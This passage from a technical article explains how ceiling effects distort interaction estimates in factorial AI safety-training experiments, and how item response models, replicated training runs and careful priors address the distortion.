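Both remedies worked because the researchers knew how the data were generated and chose the model to match. Domingue and colleagues acknowledge that the correct model may be hard to identify when the outcome is a latent variable. Their simulations are therefore strong evidence against testing interactions on raw rates with a linear model, but weaker evidence that any particular curve suits safety data.

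### Interactions that no rescaling can remove

Some conclusions hold whatever curve connects the latent trait to the raw rate. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, worked out which ones, using an invented memory experiment. Participants try to recall material after 5 or 20 seconds under two learning conditions, and recall falls more steeply in one condition than in the other. Whether forgetting is also faster in that condition depends on the curve that connects the quality of the stored information to the chance of recall. Loftus drew four possible curves. Two preserve the interaction, one removes it, and one reverses it, so that forgetting is slower in the condition where recall fell more.

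An interaction is *removable* if some order-preserving rescaling of the outcome makes it disappear. If researchers know only that the raw rate rises with the trait, they can trust only interactions in which one factor reverses or eliminates the other's effect. Psychologists call a reversal a *crossover* because the lines on a plot cross. Suppose the safe rate is 40% for the baseline, 50% with factor A, 55% with factor B and 50% with both. Factor A raises the rate without B and lowers it with B. An order-preserving rescaling can change the size of these effects but not their direction, so it can't remove the interaction.

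*Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard classification of scales behind this distinction. An ordinal scale allows any strictly increasing transformation, while an interval scale allows only a change of unit and origin. A removable interaction is therefore evidence about the trait only if the raw rate is more than an ordinal measure of it.

According to Loftus, knowing that the curve is S-shaped doesn't help in general, because one part bends upwards and another bends downwards. It does help if all four rates lie on the same part. Loftus shows that when a curve flattens towards the top, as the logistic curve does above 50%, only interactions whose lines converge towards high rates are ambiguous. If four models all score at least 50% on prompts of equal difficulty, a zero or positive raw interaction implies a positive interaction in logits, as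 in the example with 50%, 70%, 70% and 90%. A negative raw interaction, which is the kind a ceiling produces, could correspond to a positive, zero or negative interaction in logits.

Even a crossover in raw rates is reliable evidence of an interaction on the trait only if the raw rate keeps rising with the trait. In the earlier mix of harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, the raw rate did not keep rising with strictness, so two factors with additive effects on strictness produced a perfect crossover.

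Wagenmakers and colleagues also warn about *borderline nonremovable* interactions, in which the lines touch without crossing because one factor has no effect at one level of the other. In theory no rescaling can remove such an interaction, but in practice researchers have to show that the effect is exactly zero, and a nonsignificant test is poor evidence for that. The risk of error is greatest near a ceiling. With 400 prompts of difficulty −4, the running example would produce about seven unsafe replies from the baseline, one with either factor alone and none with both. A would then appear to work only without B, though it adds 2 logits in both cases.

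### The smallest effect in a 2 × 2 design

*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) restates Loftus's rule so that it can be applied without a plot. A 2 × 2 experiment yields three effects: the average effect of A, the average effect of B and the interaction. The paper shows that the smallest of the three always depends on the scale.

The interaction between A and B is smaller in size than the average effect of A exactly when A works in the same direction with and without B. Let d₀ be the effect of A without B, and d₁ its effect with B. The average effect of A is (d₀ + d₁)/2, and the interaction, halved to match, is (d₁ − d₀)/2. The sum is larger in size than the difference if d₀ and d₁ have the same sign, and smaller if they have opposite signs. The same holds for B, so if the interaction is the smallest of the three effects, neither factor changes direction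 and the interaction is removable.

It is also easy to construct a rescaling that removes it. If both factors always help, the baseline has the lowest rate and the model with both factors has the highest. Replacing the four rates, from lowest to highest, with 0, 1, 2 and 3 keeps their order and makes the interaction zero. (If the two middle rates are equal, 0, 1, 1 and 2 will do.)

In the running example, the halved interaction is 9 points at difficulty −1, while the average effect of each factor is 13 points. At difficulty 4, the halved interaction is 14 points and the average effect of each factor is 24. The interaction is the smallest effect in both cases, so we can't tell from the raw rates alone whether it exists in the trait.

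When there is a crossover, the smallest effect is an average effect, and that effect becomes unreliable. Suppose the rates are 40% with neither A nor B, 50% with A alone, 55% with B alone and 50% with both. The average effect of A is 2.5 points, while the average effect of B and half the interaction are both 7.5 points in size. A rescaling that makes the step from 50% to 55% as large as the step from 40% to 50% would reduce the average effect of A to zero. A developer could therefore be confident that A and B interfere with each other, but not that A helps on average.

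Garcia-Marques and colleagues also show that the curve need not lie between the trait and its measurement. In one of their invented examples, runners register for a 5 km race either early or late and train either alone or with a friend. Those who register late and train alone do 2 training runs a week. Training with a friend adds 1 run and registering early adds 2, so the other groups do 3 (late, with a friend), 4 (early, alone) and 5 (early, with a friend). Extra training brings diminishing returns, and the four groups finish in 30, 25, 23 and 22 minutes respectively. Early registration therefore saves 7 minutes for people who train alone but only 3 for those who train with a friend, even though the stopwatch measures their times accurately.

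Training data could also have diminishing returns. Suppose two factors each add 1,000 refusal examples, and each additional example raises θ by less than the one before. The factors would then have a negative interaction in θ itself, and correcting for the ceiling in raw rates would not remove it. A developer deciding whether to pay for both factors would want to know about this interaction, but could not conclude from it that the two kinds of examples teach the model the same thing.

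### How often researchers miss the problem

Wagenmakers and colleagues examined how well psychologists had absorbed Loftus's argument after three decades. None of 14 popular introductory statistics textbooks mentioned that rescaling can remove some interactions. Three of 12 more advanced books discussed it briefly.

They also gave 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, plots from three invented experiments. Each plot came with a conclusion about an underlying psychological process, for example that a longer delay affects young adults' memory more than older adults' memory. The respondents rated how far they agreed and explained their answers. Only four recognised the removable interaction as removable.

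The 88 articles that *Psychology and Aging* published in 2008 contained 66 significant 2 × 2 interactions, but none of the articles cited Loftus. Wagenmakers and colleagues classified 4 of the interactions as nonremovable, 20 as removable and 42 as borderline. They had to judge almost half the cases by eye because the articles did not report the necessary tests.

The survey covers one journal and respondents recruited at one psychology department and a seminar, so the exact proportions may not carry over to machine learning. The seminar was about formal models in psychology, so the respondents from it were, if anything, more likely than most to know about the problem.

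Some later studies check for this artefact. *Attentional Refreshing in the Absence of Long-Term Memory Content* tests whether its interactions survive an order-preserving change of scale. *Behavioral measures of attention and cognitive control* notes that its main interactions don't cross, and repeats the analysis with several measures of response time, including the logarithm, with nearly identical results. Similar results across scales make an artefact less likely but can't rule it out, because some other rescaling would, by definition, remove an interaction that doesn't cross.

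### Designs that reduce the ambiguity

Garcia-Marques and colleagues recommend measuring the same outcome in several ways, since different measures are unlikely to distort it identically. For a safety experiment, this could mean reporting the interaction separately for easy and hard prompts. A change of sign between them, as in the running example, would show that the raw interaction depends on difficulty. It would not prove that the latent interaction is zero, because the raw interaction also changes sign when the true latent interaction is +1, from −18 points at difficulty −1 to +51 at difficulty 4.

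Another option is to use more than two levels of each factor. Loftus describes a test called *double cancellation*, which can identify some nonremovable interactions even when no lines cross. The following rates come from one of his examples, relabelled for two training factors that a developer applies in three amounts:

| | No A | A little A | A lot of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| No B | 10% | 35% | 55% |
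| A little B | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| A lot of B | 50% | 70% | 90% |

Every rate rises from left to right and from top to bottom. Suppose a rescaling could make the effects additive, so that each cell is the sum of a value for A and a value for B. Then 70% > 65% and 45% > 35% would imply:

- a lot of B + a little A > a little B + a lot of A
- a little B + no A > no B + a little A

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves "a lot of B + no A > no B + a lot of A". But the rate is 50% with a lot of B and no A, and 55% with no B and a lot of A. This contradicts the inequality, so no rescaling can remove the interaction. If the 55% were 40%, there would be no contradiction in this test.

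The test needs nine models instead of four, and a precise rate for each. Separating 50% from 55% by two standard errors takes about 800 independent replies per model, and that estimate doesn't include variation between training runs.

The ambiguity disappears if researchers know the exact curve from the trait to the raw rate, because they can then convert the rates and test the interaction on the trait itself. Loftus gives the calculation of d′ from hits and false alarms as an example. Item response models provide such a curve for every prompt. Taking the logit of the overall rate instead can show an interaction when there is none in the trait. If half the prompts in the running example had difficulty −1 and half had difficulty 4, the overall rates would be 37%, 54%, 54% and 75%. Converting these to logits gives an interaction of +0.28, although the interaction in θ is zero.

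## Estimating the interaction on the latent scale

To measure an interaction on the latent trait, an analyst has to infer the positions of a few trained models on the scale from their replies. The analyst can take the logit of each cell's raw rate, or estimate θ for each model and then regress the estimates on the training factors. The most complete method includes the training factors in the item response model and estimates everything at once. The three methods can give different results for the same replies, as the running example shows. Its four models have traits of 0, 2, 2 and 4, so the true interaction is zero.

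### The logit of each cell's raw rate

Taking logits of the raw rates requires no special software, and it gives the right answer if all prompts have the same difficulty and discrimination. Benchmarks mix easy and hard prompts, however. The expected results for the earlier mix, half at difficulty −1 and half at difficulty 4, show where its false interaction comes from:

| θ | Safe replies, difficulty −1 | Safe replies, difficulty 4 | Raw rate | Logit of the raw rate |
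|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 1.8% | 37.5% | −0.513 |
| 2 | 95.3% | 11.9% | 53.6% | 0.144 |
| 4 | 99.3% | 50.0% | 74.7% | 1.081 |

Adding one factor to the baseline raises the logit by 0.66, and then adding the other raises it by a further 0.94. The difference, +0.28, is the false interaction. Between θ = 0 and θ = 2, the average rises slowly because the easy prompts are approaching their ceiling and the hard ones have barely left their floor. Between 2 and 4, the average rises faster because the hard prompts begin to respond to changes in θ.

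There is a simple formula for this. If all discriminations are 1, the slope of the logit of the raw rate at a given θ is

slope = 1 − V / (p̄(1 − p̄))

where p̄ is the raw rate and V is the variance, across prompts, of the chance of a safe reply. If all the prompts are equally difficult, V is zero and the slope is 1 everywhere. In the mixed benchmark, the slope is 0.46 at θ = 0, 0.30 at θ = 2 and 0.68 at θ = 4. Equal steps in the trait therefore produce unequal steps in the logit.

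The sign of the error depends on where the models are on the latent scale. If all four models had traits one unit lower, at −1, 1, 1 and 3, the same benchmark would give a false interaction of −0.28.

The problem persists when prompt difficulties are spread more evenly than in a mix of only very easy and very hard prompts. With equal numbers of prompts at difficulties −2, 0 and 2, the four models have raw rates of 50%, 79%, 79% and 95%. The interaction is −12 points in raw rates and +0.40 in logits. An analyst using percentage points would conclude that the factors are partly redundant, but would conclude that they reinforce each other after taking logits to correct for the ceiling. The logit overcorrects because the slope rises back towards 1 as the raw rate approaches 100%.

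The error can be milder in the middle of the range. If the difficulties are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the logit of the raw rate is roughly θ/√(1 + 0.35s²), where θ is measured from the average difficulty. This is nearly linear in θ, so it shrinks all effects by about the same factor without creating an interaction. For s = 2 the factor is about 0.65, so a true interaction of 1 would appear as about 0.65.

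Switching from a linear to a logistic regression helps only if the regression also has a term for each prompt. With only A, B and their product, the model has four coefficients for four cells, so it reproduces the four raw rates exactly, and its interaction coefficient is the same +0.28. The logistic regressions of Domingue and colleagues kept the false-positive rate at 5% because their simulated observations had no prompts that differed in difficulty.

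### Estimating each trait first

In the *two-stage* approach, the analyst first uses the prompt curves to estimate a θ for each trained model from its full row of scores, usually with difficulties and discriminations from an outside calibration. The analyst then runs an ordinary regression of those estimates on A, B and AB. In a 2 × 2 experiment with equal numbers of runs, the coefficient on AB is the interaction formula applied to the average θ in each cell.

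This removes the mixed-difficulty error because the estimate accounts for each prompt's difficulty. A model that passes 73% of the easy prompts and 2% of the hard ones gets a θ of about 0, and one that passes 99% and 50% gets about 4.

However, errors from the first stage carry over into the second. The most damaging is the shrinkage of posterior modes towards the prior, which already produced a false interaction of about −0.2 with 300 prompts at −2, 0 and 2. With 30 prompts, the posterior modes for models at 0, 2, 2 and 4 would typically be 0, 1.6, 1.6 and 2.7, and the false interaction grows to −0.5. Short adaptive tests are therefore risky for estimating interactions, even when they rank models well.

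Maximum likelihood uses no prior, so it does not shrink the estimates. On expected scores it recovers 0, 2, 2 and 4 exactly. However, it gives no finite estimate for a model with only safe replies, and dropping such a model would remove the most successful runs from the cell where the interaction appears.

Random measurement error remains even without shrinkage, and how much harm it does depends on the role of θ in the analysis. Perrett and Kanopka examine a trait that is a *confounder*, a variable that influences both the treatment and the outcome. In their example, motivated students are more likely to attend college and also earn more later, so an estimate of college's effect on earnings has to adjust for motivation. Adjusting for a questionnaire score, or for a 2PL estimate from the same questionnaire, leaves some confounding in place because both measure motivation with error. The estimated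 effect is therefore biased, and its intervals contain the true value less often than they should.

Measurement error does less harm in a factorial training experiment, where the researcher decides which models get which factors and θ is the outcome. Random error in an outcome makes an estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. A regression with several runs per cell automatically accounts for most of this noise, because its standard error is based on the spread of estimates within each cell, which includes both real differences between runs and measurement error.

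It does not capture the calibration error, which all the runs share, or differences in noise between cells. The regression usually assumes the same noise in every cell, but in this example, with 300 prompts, the measurement error is 0.15 at θ = 0 and 0.28 at θ = 4.

A two-stage analysis with maximum-likelihood estimates is thus a reasonable choice for a long benchmark on which every run produces a fair number of unsafe replies, but a poor choice for a short or easy benchmark.

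### Putting the training factors inside the item response model

The *one-stage* approach never fixes θ at a single number. It keeps the 2PL curve for each prompt and puts the hierarchical model's equation in place of the trait:

θ = μ + αA + βB + γAB + u

Here γ is again the interaction, and u is the deviation of the individual training run. Psychometricians call this an *explanatory item response model* because it uses known facts about the respondent to explain the trait, instead of only measuring it.

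For the mixed benchmark, the four models' logits on prompts of difficulty −1 are 1, 3, 3 and 5. On prompts of difficulty 4 they are −4, −2, −2 and 0. The interaction is zero within each group of prompts, so γ = 0 fits both. The raw-rate method averages first and takes logits afterwards, whereas this model compares logits for the same prompt. (The analyst can't take the logit of an individual reply, which is 0 or 1 and has no finite logit. That is why the method needs a likelihood and not just a spreadsheet.)

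Fitting works like calibration, except that the software gives each model's trait a normal distribution with mean μ + αA + βB + γAB and the standard deviation of u, rather than the same standard normal distribution for every model.

With this change, the model now pulls uncertain runs towards the average of their own cell. A noisy run with both factors moves towards the other runs with both factors, so the shrinkage no longer reduces the distance between cells.

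In the Bayesian version, the software produces thousands of *posterior draws*. Each draw is a complete set of plausible values for the difficulties, the traits, the run-to-run variation and γ. In some draws, a group of prompts is harder and the traits are higher to match, and γ shifts accordingly. The interval is the middle 95% of the γ values, so it reflects the uncertainty in all of these quantities.

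*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (2026) fitted a closely related model to data from a factorial training experiment. The experiment was about language learning rather than alignment, and tested whether language models carry a preference for hierarchical grammar from one language to another. It crossed two kinds of evidence in the first language, three overlap conditions and four first languages, which gave 24 cells. The researchers trained 72 models independently, using three random seeds per cell. For each benchmark, they modelled the logit of each response as the sum of an average for the cell, a term for the item and a term for the training run.

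That is a Rasch model that includes the training conditions. The item term corresponds to −b, and all discriminations are 1. Each cell's mean is a free parameter, so the interaction between any two factors can be computed for each of the 16,000 posterior draws as μ₁₁ − μ₁₀ − μ₀₁ + μ₀₀.

The study also shows that an outside calibration isn't always necessary. The researchers treated the item terms as draws from a normal distribution and estimated its spread from the experiment's own responses. A safety team could do the same for a first analysis, without calibrating hundreds of prompts on other companies' models. But it would have to do without a separate discrimination for each prompt, because a dozen runs contain very little information about discriminations.

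The priors are worth checking even here. *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* gives each cell average a normal prior with a standard deviation of 2.5 logits, which implies a standard deviation of 5 for a two-by-two interaction. In the running example, with three runs per cell and 300 prompts, that prior would create a false interaction of only about −0.01, compared with −0.2 for the standard normal prior on individual traits.

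Many statistical tools for evaluations have a similar structure but use a different scale. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends fitting a single statistical model to the scores of many language models on the same questions, with a fixed effect for each language model and a random effect for each question. In a comparison of six language models on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, this approach changed which claims about the ranking a reader should believe. The result also depended on specifying the random effects correctly, which the researchers failed to do in their first attempt.

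The method fits a repeated-measures analysis of variance or a linear mixed model directly to the scores. Its question effects account for all models having faced the same questions, but because those effects are in percentage points, they do not correct for ceilings and floors. A factorial experiment needs the logistic version.

### Training runs as the unit of replication

A fixed effect for each language model is suitable when the question is about those particular models, such as which of six products scores highest. In a training experiment, however, the question is about the training method. Repeating the same recipe with another random seed would produce a model with a somewhat different θ. Claims about the recipe have to allow for this variation, which the term u represents.

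With one run per cell, the interaction between the four traits is

θ₁₁ − θ₁₀ − θ₀₁ + θ₀₀ = γ + (u₁₁ − u₁₀ − u₀₁ + u₀₀)

The replies depend only on the total on the left. More prompts make the estimate of that total more precise, but the data can't separate the recipe's effect from chance variation in the four runs.

The same limit applies to *DEPART* (2026), a study of how evenly language models perform across languages. It covers seven models, about 18 benchmarks and 54 languages, with one score for each combination. Its statistical model includes interactions between any two of these factors, such as a language model being unusually weak in one language. It omits the three-way interaction because, with only one score per combination, that interaction can't be distinguished from residual noise.

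A Bayesian model with one run per cell will still return an interval for γ, but the interval's width comes mostly from the prior on the run-to-run variation. A reader cannot tell this from the interval alone.

The following table shows the standard error of γ in the running example, for prompts of difficulty −2, 0 and 2 in equal numbers. It assumes known difficulties and an invented run-to-run standard deviation of 0.3 in θ:

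| Runs per cell | 300 prompts | 3,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

Using ten times as many prompts reduces the standard error by about 15%, while using three times as many training runs reduces it by 42%. Many papers report thousands of prompts and a single run because prompts are much cheaper, but extra prompts can't replace extra runs.

Leaving u out of the analysis is worse than having few runs, because the analysis then treats every reply as independent evidence about the recipe. With one run per cell and 300 prompts, the estimated standard error would be 0.39 instead of 0.72, and the interaction would appear significant 28% of the time when γ is zero. With 3,000 prompts, the standard error would be 0.12 instead of 0.61, and the false-positive rate would be 69%. Moving to the latent scale does not fix this, because the error comes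 from what the analyst counts as a repetition.

Even a correct analysis can miss a real interaction if there are too few runs. With three runs per cell, the 12 models leave eight degrees of freedom for estimating run-to-run variation, and the 95% interval for the interaction is about ±1.0. Suppose the factors reinforce each other, so that the model with both has a trait of 5 instead of 4. This interaction of 1 is half the effect of either factor alone. An experiment with three runs per cell would detect it about half the time, and one with ten would detect it about 97% of the time.

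Because of the ceiling, a small experiment can produce a false interaction on raw rates even when it lacks the power to find a true one on the latent scale. With the same 12 models and no latent interaction (γ = 0), the interaction in raw rates would average −12 points with a standard error of 4.7, and it would be significant in a conventional test in roughly 60% of experiments.

### Evidence from psychometrics

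Psychometricians noticed in the 1990s that item response models might prevent this problem in factorial experiments. The standard test for such experiments is analysis of variance (ANOVA). Embretson (1996), in *Item Response Theory Models and Spurious Interaction Effects in Factorial ANOVA Designs*, compared interactions in total test scores with interactions in the underlying trait. She specified an interaction on the trait and used an item response model to derive the average total scores expected in a very large sample.

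The total scores often showed an interaction when there was none on the trait, and when there was one, their estimate of it was biased toward zero. The difficulty of the test determined both the direction and the size of the error. Likewise, in the running example, the same four models appear redundant on easy prompts and mutually reinforcing on hard ones. Strong ceilings can even reverse the sign of an interaction. With prompts at −2, 0 and 2, a true interaction of +1 appears as −9 points.

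Embretson's method isolates the effect of the scale. Because it uses expected scores, though, it can't be used to judge how well estimated traits perform in a study of realistic size, where the first stage adds noise and shrinkage to the estimates.

Most of the simulations that address that question concern *moderated regression*, in which a researcher predicts an outcome from two variables and their product, which represents the interaction. Simulations of yes-or-no items, such as Kang and Waller's (2005), found that testing for an interaction on the trait with raw scores produced too many false positives, and that replacing the raw scores with estimates from a suitable item response model could reduce the excess.

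Morse, Johanson and Griffeth (2012), in *Using the Graded Response Model to Control Spurious Interactions*, extended this to items with more than two possible scores. They used the *graded response model*, which gives each item a threshold for every grade above the lowest:

P(grade k or higher) = σ(a(θ − bₖ))

With two grades there is one threshold, and the formula reduces to the 2PL. The extension is relevant to safety evaluations in which a judge grades each reply from 1 to 5. If an item has a discrimination of 1 and thresholds of −3, −2, −1 and 0, the four models of the running example would get average grades of 4.06, 4.81, 4.81 and 4.97. These averages show an interaction of −0.58 grades, although there is no interaction on the latent trait.

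Morse and colleagues again found inflated false-positive rates with raw scores, but only under some conditions, so in others the item response model had little to correct. Rescaling the data with the graded response model reduced the inflation, though it did not necessarily bring the rate back to exactly 5%.

False interactions arise mainly when a test has too many easy or too many hard items for the people who take it. Domingue and colleagues, citing Embretson as well as Kang and Waller, explain that the total score then becomes a curved function of the trait, and the curve produces the false interaction. When the items' difficulty is centred on the respondents' trait levels, the errors above and below the middle tend to cancel. An item response model therefore helps most when a benchmark is clearly too easy or too hard for the models in the experiment, and adds little when they score around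 50%.

The item response model also adds little when the raw rates on prompts of a single type show a crossover, because no order-preserving rescaling can eliminate a crossover, as Embretson also notes. The model is then useful for estimating the size of the interaction, not for deciding whether it exists.

No published study seems to have fitted an explanatory item response model to a factorial alignment-training experiment, so the advantage of the latent scale for such experiments is inferred from the mathematics and from simulations of human tests. The mathematics applies directly, because a ceiling distorts a benchmark's raw rate in the same way as an exam score. How well the estimates would perform is less certain, because simulated test-takers are independent and usually number in the hundreds, while a training experiment may have a dozen related models.

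The one-stage model is also the least tested of the three methods for this purpose. Embretson compared scales, and Morse and colleagues used a two-stage procedure, rescaling the scores before running the regression. Their rescaling already reduced false positives, which suggests that most of the benefit comes from having the right curves. The reason to estimate everything at once is how it handles shrinkage and uncertainty, which matters more with 12 runs than with 500 students.

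### Software for hierarchical analysis

A team fitting the one-stage model can build on *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a framework from the UK AI Security Institute for analysing AI evaluations with hierarchical Bayesian models. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues note that advanced evaluations often have a nested structure, such as repeated attempts within tasks and tasks within domains, and that testing the most advanced systems is expensive. Hierarchical models suit these conditions because they pool information across levels and still give the uncertainty of each estimate.

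The accompanying software from UK AISI includes statistical models, plots and recommended checks of model fit, and users can add their own models. A factorial safety experiment would fit this structure, with replies nested within training runs, runs nested within cells, and the same prompts used in every run. The analyst would have to specify the training-run term explicitly, because a table of replies looks the same whether the replies come from 12 independent training runs or from 12 evaluations of four models.

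Prompts can be related as well. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn and Gray propose a Bayesian hierarchical model that groups prompts by their *embeddings* (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), so that similar prompts no longer count as independent evidence. They report that it reduced mean absolute error by 4 to 73% on adversarial robustness benchmarks.

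In a training experiment, similar prompts make the estimate of each run's trait look more precise than it is. With several runs per cell, part of the error in these estimates appears as variation between runs and correctly widens the interval for γ, but with only one run per cell the error can't be detected.

### What a report of an interaction needs

A reader can't judge a claimed interaction without three pieces of information: how many independent training runs each cell contains, the interval for γ, and the interaction on both scales. For the running example with γ = 0, a typical result might look like this:

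| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs per cell | 3 | |
| Interaction in raw rates | −12 points | −23 to −1 |
| Interaction on the latent scale (γ) | 0.0 | −1.0 to +1.0 |

The number of runs has to count only models trained separately from different seeds. Sampling several replies from one trained model, or evaluating it on several benchmarks, does not add runs. If all the cells used the same base model, the report should include that too, because the interaction might differ for another base model.

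The raw shortfall of 12 points is real for anyone who uses these prompts, but the latent row shows no sign that one factor weakens the other. However, the latent interval includes interactions half the size of either factor's effect, in both directions. A developer could therefore say that the ceiling alone would produce the raw shortfall, but not that the experiment showed the factors to be independent.

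The interaction estimate moves to about zero on the latent scale, which counts in favour of a ceiling effect. Reporting only whether each result is significant would hide this. The raw interaction in the table is significant and the latent one isn't, but a latent estimate of −0.8 with an equally wide interval wouldn't be significant either, and it would lend some support to redundancy.

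## What a latent scale cannot recover when almost every response is safe

An item response model can remove the bias that a ceiling creates in an interaction estimate, but it can't recover information that the replies don't contain. If a model gives one unsafe reply to 1,000 prompts, very few replies distinguish it from a slightly more or less cautious model, so its trait estimate has a large standard error. If it gives no unsafe replies, the estimate depends on the prior.

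### How much a reply adds to the estimate

Statisticians measure the evidence in a reply by its *Fisher information*. For a prompt that follows the 2PL, it is

I(θ) = a²P(1 − P)

where P is the model's chance of a safe reply and a is the prompt's discrimination. The information from independent replies adds up, and the standard error of a maximum-likelihood estimate of θ is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. A reply is most informative when its outcome is hardest to predict, at P = 50%. When a safe reply is almost certain, getting one barely changes the estimate.

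The following values are for 1,000 prompts of equal difficulty with a discrimination of 1:

| Chance of a safe reply | Expected unsafe replies | Standard error of the raw rate | Standard error of θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1.6 points | 0.06 |
| 90% | 100 | 0.9 points | 0.11 |
| 99% | 10 | 0.3 points | 0.32 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.1 points | 1.0 |

Near the ceiling, P(1 − P) is almost equal to 1 − P, so the total information is about the expected number of unsafe replies. Ten unsafe replies give a standard error of about 1/√10, regardless of the number of safe replies. The last row is optimistic, because a model with a 99.9% chance of replying safely would have a 37% chance of giving no unsafe replies, in which case the estimate has no finite value.

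When almost every response is safe, models are hard to tell apart by either their trait estimates or their raw rates. The trait estimates become less precise as the rates approach 100%. The standard errors of the raw rates shrink, but the differences between models shrink faster. Two models with safe-response rates of 50% and 73% are one logit apart and differ by about 10 standard errors on the latent scale. Two models at 99% and 99.6% are also one logit apart, but they differ by only 1.6 standard errors. The raw rates differ by nearly the same amounts, 11 and 1.7 standard errors, because converting rates to logits stretches the difference and the noise together.

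### The safest cell dominates the error

An interaction combines four trait estimates, so its sampling variance is the sum of theirs. Suppose the running example, with traits of 0, 2, 2 and 4, has one model per cell, each model answers 200 prompts, and the item parameters are known:

| Difficulty of the prompts | Error in θ, baseline | Error in θ, one factor | Error in θ, both factors | Error in the interaction |
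|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

On the easy prompts, the model with both factors contributes three quarters of the variance. It is expected to give 1.3 unsafe replies if the factors have no interaction and 0.5 if they have an interaction of +1, so an experimenter would have to use a difference of about one reply to distinguish the two cases.

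Each model would need almost 1,500 prompts of difficulty −1 to match the precision of 200 prompts of difficulty 2. If only easy prompts are available, adding them to the safest model's set improves precision the most per prompt. Giving that model 1,000 prompts while the other three stay at 200 reduces the error in the interaction from 1.00 to 0.63.

These figures leave out the variation between training runs, which better prompts don't reduce.

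### When every reply is safe

If a model replies safely to every prompt, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of a safe reply, σ(a(θ − b)). Each probability keeps rising with θ, so the product has no maximum and the maximum-likelihood estimate is infinite. A prior makes the estimate finite, but how high the estimate is then depends on the prior's width.

This is quite likely to happen in the running example. On 200 prompts of difficulty −1, the model with both factors has a 26% chance of giving only safe replies. Suppose it does, and the other three models score exactly as expected. With a normal prior centred on 0 for each trait, the posterior modes give the following results:

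| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimated θ with both factors (true value 4) | Apparent interaction (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 4.9 | +1.0 |
| 10 | 7.0 | +3.0 |

The replies are the same in every row, yet an analyst with a narrow prior would conclude that the factors are partly redundant, and one with a wide prior would conclude that they strongly reinforce each other. A wider prior reduces shrinkage when each model has a fair number of unsafe replies, but it isn't a neutral choice when a model has a perfect score.

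The explanatory item response model handles a single perfect run better because it uses other runs from the same cell to help estimate that run's position on the latent scale. If every run in the cell is perfect, though, the estimate of the cell's average depends on its own prior in the same way.

When all 200 replies are safe, the 95% lower limit for the chance of a safe reply is 98.5%, which corresponds to θ = 3.2 on these prompts. If the other three traits were known exactly, the interaction would be at least −0.8, with no upper limit. A report could give that one-sided result, or at least show the estimate under several priors.

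The choice of estimator matters for human tests too. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (Choi, 2026) studies a model whose trait runs from 0 (no mastery of a subject) to 1 (full mastery). When Choi reanalyzed five questions from the LSAT, the American law-school entrance exam, a perfect score was estimated as 67%, 75% or 100% mastery, depending on the estimator. Choi points out that a finite estimate can be mistaken for a measurement, while an infinite one is an obvious failure.

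### The spread among the safest models on Anthropic Red Team

Spagliardi and colleagues say that one advantage of item response theory is that it separates models at the ceiling. On Anthropic Red Team, for example, the 67 models with raw rates above 95% have latent traits (θ) from 1.19 to 6.06. Two of these models, with raw rates of 95.7% and 99.9%, differ by nearly five units of θ.

The benchmark has 1,000 prompts, so these rates correspond to 43 unsafe replies and one. That difference is far too large to be chance, and it is equally clear from the raw rates. Finer distinctions near the top of the scale are less certain because they depend on very few replies. If all the prompts had equal difficulty and a discrimination of 1, the two models would be 3.8 logits apart, and 2.3 of those logits, more than half the distance, would depend on the nine replies that separate ten unsafe replies from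 one.

If one model gives five unsafe replies in 1,000 and another gives one, the logits of their safe rates differ by 1.6. But if the models were equally safe and had six unsafe replies between them, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. The 95% interval for the logit runs from 5.2 to 10.6 for the model with one unsafe reply, compared with 2.8 to 3.4 for a model with 43. A judge that wrongly marked 0.5% of replies as unsafe would add about five unsafe replies to each model's count, which is more than the differences among the safest models.

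The prior also strongly influences estimates at the top of the scale. Spagliardi and colleagues report posterior modes under a standard normal prior, which pulls each estimate toward 0 in proportion to its distance from 0. At θ = 6.06, the pull is as strong as that of six additional unsafe replies to prompts with a discrimination of 1. The prior therefore influenced this estimate more than the single observed failure did, unless that failure was on a prompt with exceptionally high discrimination.

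Other benchmarks in the study have the same problem and fewer prompts. On HarmBench, 19 models with raw rates between 0.95 and 1.00 spread over a broad range of θ, although a rate of 0.95 means only 20 unsafe replies. On SimpleSafetyTests, which has 100 prompts, a model with a rate above 0.95 has at most four unsafe replies.

The wide range of θ is evidence that the models near 96% differ from those near 100%, but not that the 2PL can rank the models near 100%, or measure the distances between them, any better than a count of their unsafe replies can.

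### Perfect scores in simulation

To test whether another scale would help, Choi simulated examinees whose answers followed the 2PL, then raised their average trait while keeping the questions the same. He compared 2PL estimates with estimates from his bounded model and looked at the best fifth of the examinees:

| Average trait | Perfect scores | Rank correlation with the truth, 2PL | Rank correlation with the truth, bounded model | Distinct 2PL estimates |
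|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.545 | 0.537 | 369 |
| 2 | 7.4% | 0.375 | 0.367 | 113 |
| 3 | 24.7% | 0.276 | 0.281 | 43 |

The ranking worsened by almost the same amount on both scales. Examinees with perfect scores have identical data, so no model can separate them. Choi had hoped the bounded scale would do better, which makes the null result more convincing.

In another simulation, Choi measured how well the raw score and a 2PL item response model recovered an examinee's expected share of correct answers on a bank of 25 questions. The 2PL did worse when examinees with an average trait of 3 answered the whole bank. Its typical error was 0.094, compared with 0.054 for the raw score, because a standard normal prior pulled this strong group's estimates towards the weaker group used for calibration. When examinees from the original population answered only the 12 easy questions, the error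 was 0.100 for the 2PL and 0.238 for the raw score.

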